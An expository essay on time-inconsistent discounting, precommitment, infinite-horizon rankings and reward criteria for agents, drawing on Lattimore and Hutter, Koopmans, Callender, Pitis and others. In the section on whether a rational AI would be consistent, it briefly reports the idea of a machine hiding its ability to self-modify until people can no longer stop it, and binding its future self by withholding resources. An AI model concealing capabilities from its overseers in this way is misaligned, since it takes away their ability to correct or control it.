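If an agent ties its weights to calendar dates, however, it can keep to its plans whatever shape the weights take. For example, it could give full weight to everything before 2100 and none to anything afterwards. An agent that always looks exactly a thousand years ahead may not keep to its plans, because its cut-off moves every year. Even hyperbolic weights can be consistent if the agent measures t from the day it was switched on rather than from the present.

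*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes another consistent scheme, power discounting, which gives a reward at age t the weight t^(−β), with β greater than 1. If β = 2, about half of the remaining weight always lies within a period equal to the agent's present age, so its effective horizon is about ten steps at age 10 and about a hundred at age 100. The agent becomes more patient as it gets older, but it never overturns a plan, because it gave future dates the same relative weights when it was younger.

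### An agent that postpones for ever

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which inconsistency leaves an agent with nothing. A prize is worth 1/2 if the agent takes it at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent can take it only once. Suppose it gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and none to later steps. At the first step it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At the second step it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never takes the prize, even though it always intends to take it at the next step.

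An exponential discounter calculates the value of each possible delay in advance. After t delays the prize is worth (t + 1)/(t + 2), which the agent multiplies by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values are 0.5 with no delay, 0.6 with one, 0.6075 with two and 0.583 with three, so the agent plans to delay twice. After two delays it still prefers to stop there, and it takes the prize of 3/4.

Programs that play games often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so their cut-off moves forward with each turn. Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes serious trouble, probably because few games keep offering a slightly better prize for waiting. They also prove a limit on how much an agent can lose, by its original standards, when its discount weights are nearly consistent over time. Rounding exponential weights, or cutting them off far enough ahead, does little damage.

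Lamont and colleagues reproduced the endless postponement in a simulation. At each step the agent could collect a reward of 4 or move along a path that gave nothing for five steps and 1,000 on the sixth. At one of eleven settings for hyperbolic discounting, the agent planned at every step to collect 4 now and start along the path at the next step. It broke that plan 200 times in a row and earned 792, while an agent that kept to the path earned 33,000. At the other ten settings it never broke a plan, because the same option was clearly better at every step. Exponential agents kept to their plans at every setting, but the most impatient of them still earned only 792 because of steep discounting.

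### What an agent can do if it sees the problem coming

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example in which an agent loses utility because it doesn't foresee that it will abandon its plan. The agent weights utility by 1 now, 1/2 one step later and 1/3 two steps later. It can buy a gym membership, with a utility of −1, then exercise, with a utility of −16, and then enjoy a benefit of 30. At the start, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the agent buys the membership. At the next step, exercise is worth −16 and the benefit is worth 15, so the agent goes home instead.

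If the agent does not foresee this, it ends up with −1. If it does foresee this, it never buys the membership and ends up with 0. To get the full value of 1, it needs some way to make its later self exercise.

Strotz called this precommitment and began his article with Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. His other examples included savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to receive his university salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest on the earlier payments. Commitment also prevents an agent from responding to things it did not expect, and Strotz thought this was the main reason people do not commit themselves more often.

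An agent that cannot commit to a plan can treat its later selves as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter assign a separate player to each time step and look for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player would gain by changing only its own. They prove that at least one always exists in their setting. The agent that looks only two steps ahead has two equilibria. If it expects its next self to take the prize, it should wait, because 2/3 is more than 1/2. If it expects its next self to wait, it should take the prize now, because anything later falls beyond its horizon. The agent takes the prize at odd-numbered steps in one equilibrium and at even-numbered steps in the other. The first self prefers the even-numbered steps and gets 2/3 of a unit, whereas an agent without foresight got nothing.

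But the two equilibria yield different rewards, and the theory does not determine which one the selves will play. Lattimore and Hutter take this as a further reason to use consistent weights from the start. The same ambiguity makes it harder to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. If the agent in the gym example goes home, an observer has to decide whether it is doing what it wants or failing to do what it wanted earlier.

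### Would a rational AI be consistent?

Miller and Yampolskiy warn that researchers who study artificial general intelligence often implicitly assume that a rational machine would be time-consistent. Economists call an agent rational if it can rank all its options, its rankings contain no cycles, and it picks the option it ranks highest. An agent can meet these conditions on Monday and again on Tuesday with a different ranking. Miller and Yampolskiy think an agent and its later self can disagree and both be rational, just as two people can.

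They describe several ways a machine might acquire time-inconsistent preferences. Its goals might emerge unpredictably from its code, and most possible discount functions are inconsistent. It might learn its goals from people, who are often inconsistent themselves. A group whose members all discount exponentially, but at different rates, can also have inconsistent preferences.

One reply is that a capable machine would notice that its preferences will reverse and would rewrite them, and Miller and Yampolskiy work out how. Suppose a machine gives utility t days away a weight of 1/(1 + t). On Monday it learns that on Tuesday it will have to choose between 16 units of utility that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday these are worth 8 and 10, so it prefers to wait, but on Tuesday they will be worth 16 and 15, so it will take the 16. It can prevent this reversal by changing its weights on Monday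 to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday, with m = 1, the options are still worth 8 and 10, so it waits.

This change ties the weights to a date, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem requires, so the machine keeps using the weights it set on Monday. It still does not discount exponentially. On Monday, delaying a reward from that day to Tuesday halved its weight. After 99 days, a further day of delay reduces the weight by only about 1%. A machine that began very impatient would thus become patient, simply because the weights it set on Monday differ little between one distant day and the next.

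Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why a machine might not make the change, at least at first. Its creators may have blocked it from altering its goals, or it may dislike altering them. It may be able to bind its later self in another way, such as by leaving that self less information or fewer resources. It may want to hide its ability to change itself until people can no longer stop it. It may be too busy, because a delay of even a few nanoseconds could put some distant resources permanently out of reach. Clocks also run at different speeds for fast-moving objects and near large masses, so the machine may have no single measure of elapsed time to use in the formula.

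These reasons vary in strength. Being busy only postpones the change, and a machine could deal with relativity by choosing one clock, although its later self might have a reason to tamper with that clock. A block on self-modification is a more serious obstacle, and developers may well want one for other reasons. A machine blocked in this way would still have reason to bind its later self in other ways, and these could be harder to predict than a change to its goals. Miller and Yampolskiy advise programmers who can choose a machine's utility function to choose a consistent one, because an inconsistent machine does not even share the values of its future self.

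### Does exploitation show that inconsistency is irrational?

The standard objection to inconsistent preferences is that others can profit from them. Suppose the hyperbolic agent from the first example is due to receive $100 on day 30. Today a trader offers to replace this with $110 on day 31, for a fee of 50 cents. The swap is worth about 99 cents to the agent, so it accepts. On day 30 the trader offers to swap back, giving the agent its $100 immediately for a fee of $5. The agent prefers $95 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $91.67 to it, so it accepts again. It has now paid $5.50 in fees to receive the same $100 on day 30 that it would have received by refusing both offers.

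An agent that foresees the second swap will refuse the first, so the scheme works only on an agent that fails to predict its own behaviour. But even an agent with foresight has present and later selves that disagree, and it may still have to use resources to bind itself to a plan or give up plans it would have liked to carry out.

The philosopher Craig Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, doubts that this argument establishes exponential discounting as a standard of rationality. His first point is that the experiments usually cited against people do not show any change of mind. He uses three conditions that the economist Yoram Halevy set out:

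- Stationarity: delaying two rewards by the same amount does not change how the agent ranks them today.
- Consistency: the ranking of two dated rewards does not change as time passes.
- Invariance: if both the rewards and the moment of choice move by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

Any two of these imply the third. Most experimenters ask all their questions on a single day, which tests only stationarity. Someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, violates stationarity. That person might still wait for the $110 when day 30 comes, and a trader would then gain nothing from the second swap. Callender cites an experiment in rural Nigeria in which researchers questioned people twice. They found that 43.4% violated consistency, but only about half of those also violated stationarity. Some who changed their minds had lost income they were counting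 on, which is a good reason to want money sooner.

An agent whose preferences depend on the date, like the machine with the fixed cut-off in 2100, can be consistent without having stationary preferences. Some economists now defend "time-consistent hyperbolic discounting" of this kind, for example because people can expect their circumstances to change over a finite life. Uncertainty about a risk can also produce hyperbolic weights, and an agent that changes its plan after learning about the risk is not necessarily inconsistent.

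Callender also questions whether an agent is irrational just because it can be exploited. To exploit someone, a trader has to know that the person will switch, when, and at what price. In *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, he compares someone who discounts at 5% at every step with someone who discounts at 4.99% at one step and 5% at the rest. A trader could in principle profit from the second person, but it is hard to believe that this difference makes that person irrational.

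This defence is weaker for a computer program than for a person. Anyone with a copy of the program can run it repeatedly to find the exact prices at which it switches, and the program may make thousands of trades a day. Its designer may hardly care whether it counts as irrational, since it would lose money either way. How much it loses depends on how far its discount weights are from consistent ones and on who can trade with it.

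Callender's best argument for exponential discounting rests on more than exploitation. Its published version, *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (Callender 2023), starts from the idea that position in time should not matter in itself, and separates two meanings of that idea. Preferences must be consistent if it should not matter whether a date is present or still to come, and invariant if the calendar date should not matter. Together, consistency and invariance imply stationarity and so, with the usual axioms about utility, exponential discounting. The argument does not fix the discount rate, because both conditions allow the length of the wait between two rewards to matter. An agent that discounts a reward by 90% for each day of delay satisfies them, as does an agent that does not discount.

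Callender does not find the argument compelling, mainly because people's tastes and circumstances change and they need not defer to what they wanted ten years ago. Smartt (2022) replies that Callender gives too little reason to reject the principle that mere position in time should not affect what we value. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, agrees with Callender that if discounting is permissible at all, discount curves of other shapes should be permissible too. But Greene thinks the right standard is not to discount, so the two disagree mainly about pure time preference rather than the shape of the curve.

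Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, argues that the standard version of the defence of pure time preference based on weakening links with one's future self can justify only an exploitable form of discounting. In this version, people have two reasons to care about their future: direct psychological connections, such as memories, and the unbroken chain of such connections that runs through a life. For example, suppose half of a person's concern rests on the chain and never fades, while the other half rests on direct connections and fades by 10% a year. Total concern falls by 5% in the first year but by only about 1% in the twenty-first. The discount rate therefore falls with delay, as in hyperbolic discounting, so the person's plans can reverse.

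A seemingly sensible kind of foresight can also make an agent inconsistent. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that a forward-looking agent should care about its overall well-being in every future period, including how it will then feel about its own future, and that such an agent must be time-inconsistent. Suppose an agent's well-being today is today's utility, plus 0.4 times its well-being tomorrow, plus 0.4² times its well-being the day after, and so on. Utility two days away then counts twice, once directly and once through tomorrow's well-being, so its total weight is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32. The weights on utility from today onwards are 1, 0.4, 0.32, 0.256 and so on, which means the first day of delay reduces the weight by 60% and each later day reduces it by 20% of what remains. Although the agent discounts future well-being exponentially,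 it does not discount utility exponentially, so it will reverse some of its plans.

### A discount factor that changes with the situation

Even a consistent agent that ignores calendar dates need not use a single discount factor. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Silviu Pitis proposes seven axioms of rationality for an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain world. The first four are versions of the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which let us represent an agent's preferences over gambles by a utility function. The fifth requires the agent to be indifferent between two policies that differ only in situations that never arise. The sixth requires that taking an action does not change the agent's ranking of the policies it might follow afterwards. The seventh requires that what happens far enough in the future makes almost no difference.

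From these axioms Pitis derives a formula for the utility of taking action a in state s and following some policy afterwards:

utility = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × (expected utility of the policy from the next state)

The derivation uses rescaling, as Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does. The sixth axiom requires the agent to rank future policies the same way before and after the action. Two utility functions that rank all gambles the same way can differ only by an added constant and a positive multiplier. The constant is the reward R, and the multiplier is the discount factor Γ. The axioms allow the multiplier to vary with the state and action.

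Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb up. Staying forever on the low path has a utility of 100, on the middle path 0, and on the high path 50. The agent also assigns utilities to plans that involve jumping down. The table compares the agent's utilities with those of a model that has a fixed discount factor of 0.9 and rewards chosen to fit the first five plans.

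| Plan | Agent's utility | Utility with a fixed factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle, walk one step, then jump down | 70 | 70 |
| From the top, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the top, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |
| Stay on the high path for ever | 50 | −30 |

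To fit the third plan, a step along the middle path must have a reward of −2, because −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70. An agent that walks there forever then gets a total of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. The same calculation gives −3 per step on the high path, for a total of −30. In the model, the middle path therefore ranks above the high one, but the agent prefers the high path. Changing the discount factor does not remove the mismatch, since the high path is exactly 10 units worse for any fixed γ below 1.

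The agent's utilities nevertheless satisfy all seven axioms. A supplement to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* reproduces these utilities by letting the discount factor vary. A step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, which gives a utility of 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50. A step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875.

A factor can even be greater than 1, so that an action increases the weight of everything after it. Suppose an agent tries to stay on the high path, but half the time it trips and slides to the middle path, from which it can get a utility of 80. Each attempt has a reward of 25 and a factor of 1.5. The utility U of always trying to stay then satisfies U = 25 + 1.5 × (U/2 + 80/2), so U = 340. The total is finite because the agent stays on the high path only half the time, so U is multiplied by 1.5/2 = 0.75, which is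 less than 1. If the agent never tripped, the sum would grow without limit, but the chance of that is zero.

Earlier theorists concluded that the discount factor can never exceed 1 because they assumed that an agent must assign a bounded utility to every sequence of states and actions, including impossible ones. Pitis rejects this assumption and compares it to asking a chess player to evaluate a game that keeps repeating the same opening move.

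A designer can often still use a fixed factor. Pitis proves that, for any γ below 1, some choice of rewards gives the same best policy as the agent's true utilities, and the same value for that policy. On the cliff, both the agent and the model jump down to the low path as soon as they can. The model's values for every other plan can differ from the agent's, which matters if the agent fails to find the best plan. A program with the fixed factor of 0.9 that never discovered the jump to the low path would leave the high path, worth 50 by the utilities it was meant to represent, for the middle one, worth −2.

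## Does an endless future force an agent to discount?

An agent that weighs all times equally keeps to its plans, as an exponential discounter does. But if it may run forever, it can have trouble choosing a plan. One unit of utility a day forever and two units a day forever both add up to infinity, so the agent cannot tell from the totals that the second is better.

The commenter Perplexed, who defended pure time preference, illustrated the problem with someone who plays the board game go and plans never to stop. A win adds one unit of utility and a loss subtracts one. Slow games take an hour, and the player wins 70% of them. Fast games take 20 minutes, and the player wins 60%. The expected total is infinite either way, but the player can compare expected utility per hour, which is 0.4 units for slow games and 0.6 for fast ones.

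Hourly rates stop helping when the local professional offers lessons. Each week of lessons costs 50 units, keeps the player away from the coffee shop, and turns 1% of the player's remaining losses into wins. If the player normally plays fast games for 40 hours a week, that is 120 games and a gain of 24 units. The first week of lessons then costs 74 units, including the 24 units not won, and brings in an extra 0.96 units every week afterwards, so it pays for itself in about 77 weeks. The second week of lessons takes slightly longer to pay for itself, and the thousandth takes nearly 80,000 years. A player who takes every lesson that will eventually pay for itself never returns to the coffee shop and loses 50 units a week forever.

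Discounting gives the player a reason to stop taking lessons. With a weekly discount factor γ, an extra 0.96 units a week from next week onwards is worth 0.96 × γ/(1 − γ) today. If γ is 0.99, that is about 95 units, more than the 74 the player gives up by not playing during the first week of lessons. Each further week of lessons adds less, because there are fewer losses left to remove, and the player gives up more by not playing, because they have become better at the game, so they stop after 12 weeks.

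| Weekly discount factor | Fall in weight over a year | Weeks of lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 65% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 41% | 12 |
| 0.999 | 5% | 182 |
| 0.9999 | 0.5% | 403 |

Any discount factor below 1 gives an answer, but the answers range from no lessons to nearly eight years of them, and the player has no basis in the story for choosing a factor.

### What Koopmans and Diamond proved

The economist Tjalling Koopmans turned this kind of difficulty into a theorem. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple assumptions about how to rank endless streams of consumption imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. He later proved a sharper version, which Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, sets out. It concerns a complete ranking, meaning one that compares every pair of streams, and makes five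 further assumptions:

- Continuity: if two streams differ only slightly in every period, their places in the ranking are close too.
- Sensitivity: a change in the first period alone can sometimes make a stream better.
- Independence: how the agent trades off some periods does not depend on what happens in the others.
- Stationarity: if two streams have the same first period, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period does not change which is better.
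- Monotonicity: a stream that is at least as good in every period is at least as good overall.

The only rankings that satisfy all five are discounted sums with a constant factor strictly between 0 and 1. Independence lets the agent value each period separately and add the results, stationarity makes the factor constant, and continuity keeps it below 1. An agent that weighs all periods equally must prefer a tiny extra amount in every period forever to one extra unit in the first period, because the tiny amounts add up to infinity. But as those amounts shrink towards zero, the stream that contains them approaches a stream with no extra at all. By continuity, no extra at all would then have to be at least as good as one extra unit, which is absurd.

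Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, asked whether impatience is unavoidable. The paper's best-known result, which he credited to Menahem Yaari, is that no complete ranking of streams with utilities between 0 and 1 can simultaneously be continuous, treat two streams as equally good when they differ only by a swap of two periods, and prefer one stream to another whenever it is better in at least one period and worse in none. The result does not assume stationarity or independence.

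A short argument shows the conflict. Suppose one stream starts with 0 and continues with a run of values for each whole number, first 1/2, then 1/3 and 2/3, then 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4, and so on. A rival stream is identical except that it starts with 1, which makes it better. In the run from 0.01 to 0.99, the original stream's 0.99 can be moved to the start of the stream, the initial 0 moved to the start of the run, and the run's other values shifted one place later. This reorders only a finite number of periods, so the new stream is exactly as good as the original. Yet it is within 0.01 of the rival in every period, and a longer run can make the gap as small as desired. Continuity therefore makes the original and the rival equally good, which contradicts the rival being better.

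Continuity looks like the easiest assumption to give up, but a program could not follow any of the complete rankings this makes possible. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can satisfy the other two conditions without continuity, or with a very weak form of it. His proof used the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that can establish that something exists without describing it. Lauwers and William Zame later showed that no such ranking has an explicit description, even if every period is simply good or bad.

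Weakening the preference for better streams allows an explicit rule, but not a very useful one. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, require only that a stream rank higher if it is worse in no period and better in all but finitely many. They construct a numerical ranking that meets this condition, is stationary and ignores the order of periods altogether. It exists if the possible utilities contain no sequence that extends endlessly both upwards and downwards, as the positive and negative whole numbers do. When the utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the rule counts how often the lowest one occurs, then the next lowest, and ranks the stream with fewer occurrences higher. If a loss is worth 1 and a win 2, the rule ranks a player who loses one game in ten for ever equal to one who loses nine in ten, because both lose infinitely often.

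An agent can also do without a complete ranking, since it only has to compare the plans it could carry out. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) identifies a utilitarian ranking for infinite populations that is as complete as a set of conditions allows. One condition is that rearranging the people in two welfare distributions in the same way must not change how the distributions compare. In a 1965 paper in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans described how Ramsey had avoided the problem by assuming a best attainable state, which he called bliss, and setting aside any path that does not approach it quickly enough. Each remaining path falls short of bliss by a finite total, and the best path has the smallest shortfall. Koopmans adapted this method to a growing population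 by replacing bliss with the highest consumption per head that the economy could maintain.

But his version counted only utility per head. Koopmans found that if larger generations count for more, it is always better to postpone the reward for an initial sacrifice a little longer, so no best path exists. Discounting solves this only if the rate is high enough. In his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975), Koopmans gave the example of a population that grows by 3% a year, for which a best path exists only if the discount rate on utility is at least 3%.

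### Objectives that do without a fixed discount

Average reward is the long-run reward per step, calculated by dividing the total reward of the first T steps by T and taking the limit as T grows. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) recommends it over discounting for tasks with no natural end. A go player that maximizes average reward will correctly play fast games. But rewards in any finite period don't affect the limit, so an agent that wastes its first million steps and then earns 1 per step does as well as an agent that earns 1 per step from the start.

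For the same reason, the reward lost to lessons doesn't affect the go player's long-run average. More lessons always raise that average towards 120 units a week, the reward for winning every game, but no finite number of weeks of lessons is enough to reach it. The player could reach 120 by taking lessons for ever at longer and longer intervals, but many different schedules would achieve this, including some in which the player loses for the first thousand years.

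A long-run average may also not exist. Hutter gives the example of rewards that come in runs of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. The running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever.

When several policies share the best average, researchers often compare their bias, which is the total reward each gains or loses relative to that average. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) describes it as a measure of reward before a policy settles into its long-run behaviour. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026), the bias of the best policy is the limit, as γ approaches 1, of its discounted value minus ρ/(1 − γ), where ρ is the average reward. An agent that earns 5 once and then 1 at every step has a bias of 4, while the agent that wastes a million steps has a bias of minus one million. Comparing bias settles many ties, but it does not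 help the go player, for whom no finite course of lessons has the best average.

The overtaking criterion ranks one stream of utilities above another if its running total is always ahead from some step onwards. In an example that Lauwers takes from Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra, one stream gives utilities of 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and so on, while another gives 0, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and so on. Both totals grow without limit, but the first stream is better by this criterion because its total is ahead by at least 0.1 at every step.

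If the lead keeps changing, the criterion doesn't rank the two streams. For example, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on and its mirror image, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, are each ahead at every fourth step. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no assignment of numbers to streams can reproduce all the rankings the criterion does give. It ranks the go player's plans clearly, but none is best, because every course of lessons eventually falls behind one that is a week longer.

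Another approach is to discount, but by as little as possible. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) defines a policy as Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor γ between some number below 1 and 1 itself. If an agent can have 5 units now or 6 at the next step, waiting is best for every γ above 5/6, so it is Blackwell optimal. A problem with finitely many states and actions always has such a policy. For tasks that end after a limited time, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a Blackwell optimal policy is also optimal without any discounting. In such tasks, a factor close enough to 1 is only a calculating device and does not change what the agent values.

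The go player has no Blackwell optimal policy, because the best number of lessons keeps rising as γ approaches 1. An example from Lauwers shows that the limit can also be misleading. A society depends on a forest. It can cut sparingly forever, which gives every generation a utility of 0.25. Or it can let the forest expand for n generations, each with a utility of 0.1, and then cut at full capacity for another n generations, each with a utility of 1. The forest is then gone, and every later generation gets 0.

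With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation, the best choice is n = 79. The forest then lasts 158 generations, and the plan is worth about 0.30 when the weights are scaled to add up to 1, compared with 0.25 for cutting sparingly. With a factor of 0.999, the forest lasts about 1,600 generations and the plan is again worth about 0.30. A discounting planner destroys the forest however close the factor is to 1, even though each of these plans has an average reward of 0.

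### The lazy immortal agent

Giving the agent a bounded utility function, so that no history, however long, is worth more than some fixed amount, prevents infinite totals but does not always solve the problem. In an example from Hutter, an agent can wait or act at each step, and receives a single reward when it first acts. If it acts at step k, the reward is (k − 1)/k, so acting at step 2 earns 1/2 and acting at step 1,000 earns 0.999. The total never exceeds 1, but waiting one more step before acting always earns a little more, so an undiscounted agent that always prefers the better of two plans will keep waiting and earn nothing.

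This agent resembles the one with a two-step horizon that never takes its prize, but the cause is different. This agent never changes its mind, but it has no best step at which to act. Waiting for ever is the worst plan, even though it looks like the limit of the good ones. This can happen even when utility is bounded.

With a discount factor of 0.999, the agent acts at step 32 and earns about 0.97. An agent that doesn't discount could also avoid the trap by accepting any plan within 1% of the highest achievable value, which here means acting at step 100 or later. Its designer then has to choose the tolerance, much as the designer of a discounting agent has to choose γ.

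A fixed lifetime also works if the agent knows it. An agent that will run for exactly m steps adds up its rewards through step m. The go player with ten years to live should take 106 weeks of lessons and then play. The lazy agent should act at its last step, but it gets nothing if someone switches it off one step early. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that designers rarely know an agent's lifetime in advance, because how long people let it run often depends on how well it performs.

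Choosing an arbitrary end date for something that will continue is worse. Koopmans considered a planner who refuses to discount but looks only a century ahead. Towards the end of the century, the planner runs down the economy's capital for what Koopmans called a "terminal splurge", leaving the next generation with nothing or only the minimum the plan requires.

### A horizon that grows with age

Hutter compared average reward with discounting for any discount weights that never rise over time and have a finite sum. He defined the discounted value at step k as a weighted average of the rewards from k onwards. His main result is that, for any bounded sequence of rewards, if the discounted value and the average reward both approach limits as the agent ages, those limits are equal.

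Either limit can exist without the other. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average is 1/2, but the value under exponential discounting has no limit because it is higher just before a 1 than just before a 0. With γ = 0.9, it alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47. If the rewards come in longer and longer runs (one 1, two 0s, three 1s and so on), the average is still 1/2, but the exponential value eventually swings between almost 0 and almost 1. This happens because the runs become much longer than the agent's horizon, so the value at the start of a run depends almost entirely on the rewards in that run.

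A longer horizon would smooth out these swings. Hutter proved that, roughly speaking, if the horizon grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average reward does. The converse holds if the horizon grows no faster than in proportion to age. Weights of 1/(k(k + 1)) satisfy both conditions, so under them either both limits exist or neither does.

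These weights are a form of power discounting, and they make the effective horizon exactly equal to the agent's age. Each weight is 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so after cancellation the weights from step k onwards sum to 1/k, and those from step 2k onwards sum to half as much, 1/(2k). Hutter recommends this kind of discounting because it requires no choice of lifetime or discount factor. He adds that people may behave similarly, since someone aged k rarely plans more than about k years ahead. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also considers weights under which the horizon grows faster than any computable function.

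The theorem compares two ways of valuing the same rewards, so it does not show that a discounting agent will choose the plan with the best average. Suppose an agent can earn 1 at every step, or earn nothing for 100 steps and 2 at every step after that. With γ = 0.95, the later rewards are worth about 1% of what they would be worth now, so the agent takes the steady 1. Average and discounted value agree in the limit on both sequences, at 1 for the first and 2 for the second, but the agent has chosen the sequence with the lower average. With Hutter's weights, the share of weight that lies at least 100 steps ahead is k/(k + 100) at age k. The delayed plan is worth twice this share, and the steady plan is worth 1, so the agent will choose the delayed plan once it is older than 100 steps.

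The same weights work surprisingly well for the go player. If age is measured in weeks, the player should play for about three years, take a week of lessons, and then take another week of lessons at longer and longer intervals. The share of time spent on lessons falls towards zero, the player eventually wins almost every game, and the average approaches 120, which no finite course of lessons can reach.

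The weakness is that a new agent has a horizon of one step. If it faced the lazy agent's choice, it would act at step 2 for half the possible reward. Its designer could make it more patient by starting the clock at 1,000 instead of 1, but would then have to choose that number. A program that people copy or restart may also have no clear age.

### Is the mathematics a reason to care less about later utility?

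Koopmans thought that an open-ended future "imposes mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought". If no usable rule can both treat all times alike and rank every endless stream of utility, nobody should demand one. An agent could discount, which gives up treating all times alike, but it could instead leave some streams unranked or accept a plan that is nearly as good as any other.

The theorems also don't determine how much to discount. Koopmans's five assumptions allow any factor below 1, so a yearly factor of 0.999999999 (a δ of one billionth) satisfies them as well as 0.95 (a δ of about 5%) does, and they cannot justify choosing the higher rate. Growth can raise the minimum discount rate, as with Koopmans's growing population, but then the rate depends on a forecast of growth and not on how much a later person's happiness matters.

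Suppose the go player learns that the coffee shop will close in 10,000 years. All the totals are now finite, and the player can work out without discounting that 795 weeks of lessons are best. The player no longer needs to discount, even though a win next year is worth exactly what it was before. The player discounted because there was no end date, so this was derived discounting, not pure time preference.

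In his Nobel lecture, Koopmans declined to settle the question from first principles. He proposed trying out a discount rate to see what it would lead people to do. In a growing economy, he found, discounting denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption because providing it would require people to consume much less now. He called this "perhaps a pity, but not a sin." He then considered an essential resource that will run out. Without discounting, everyone who lives before it runs out gets an equal share. Discounting gives earlier people more, so the resource runs out sooner and some people who would have had a share get none.

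## How does uncertainty about outcomes set a discount rate?

The go player no longer needed a discount rate once the coffee shop had a closing date. Suppose instead that nobody knows when the shop will close, but each year it has a 5% chance of closing for good. The player can find the expected total by multiplying each week's utility by the probability that the shop is still open, then adding the results. This gives the same sums as discounting by 5% a year in a shop that never closes, so the answer is still about three and a half years of lessons, but here the player discounts only because the shop might close.

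Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, explain the general case with a blackbird that waits beside a bush for raspberries to ripen. A flock of crows may arrive first and eat everything. As long as the berries are there, the chance that the crows come within the next short time dt is λ·dt, where λ (lambda) is the hazard rate. If S(t) is the probability that the berries last until time t, then

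S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − λ·dt)

so S falls at the constant proportional rate λ. Since S(0) = 1, this means that S(t) = e^(−λt). Berries with a value of V that ripen at time T are therefore worth V × e^(−λT) in expectation. An exponential discounter with a rate of λ would give the same value to berries it was certain to get.

If an agent acts in steps and has a probability p of losing all future rewards after each step, that risk gives a discount factor of γ = 1 − p. If p is 5%, γ is 0.95 and the agent collects 20 rewards on average before the end. Some researchers use 1/(1 − γ) steps as the agent's horizon, which in this case is its expected lifetime.

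Independent hazard rates add, so an agent that faces a 2% hazard of shutdown and a 3% hazard of its payer defaulting each year should discount the payment at 5% a year, on top of any pure time preference.

### When the agent does not know the hazard

An agent can rarely be sure how dangerous its situation is. In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what follows if the hazard is constant but unknown. Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low hazards are the most likely and very high ones are possible but improbable. For each possible λ the chance of survival is e^(−λt), and the agent averages these chances, weighting each by its probability density, (1/k)e^(−λ/k):

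D(t) = ∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from zero to infinity. The result is the hyperbolic discount function. The table compares an agent that knows the hazard is 5% a year with one that only expects it to be 5% on average.

| Delay in years | Weight if the agent knows the hazard | Weight if it does not | Expected hazard after surviving this long |
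|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 61% | 67% | 3.3% |
| 50 | 8.2% | 29% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 0.005% | 9% | 0.5% |

The gap arises because almost all the chance of surviving a century comes from the cases in which the hazard is low. For example, if the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 10% a year, the agent has slightly more than a 50% chance of surviving a century and about the same chance of surviving a thousand years. An agent that put the average hazard of 5% into the exponential formula would calculate these chances as 0.7% and practically zero.

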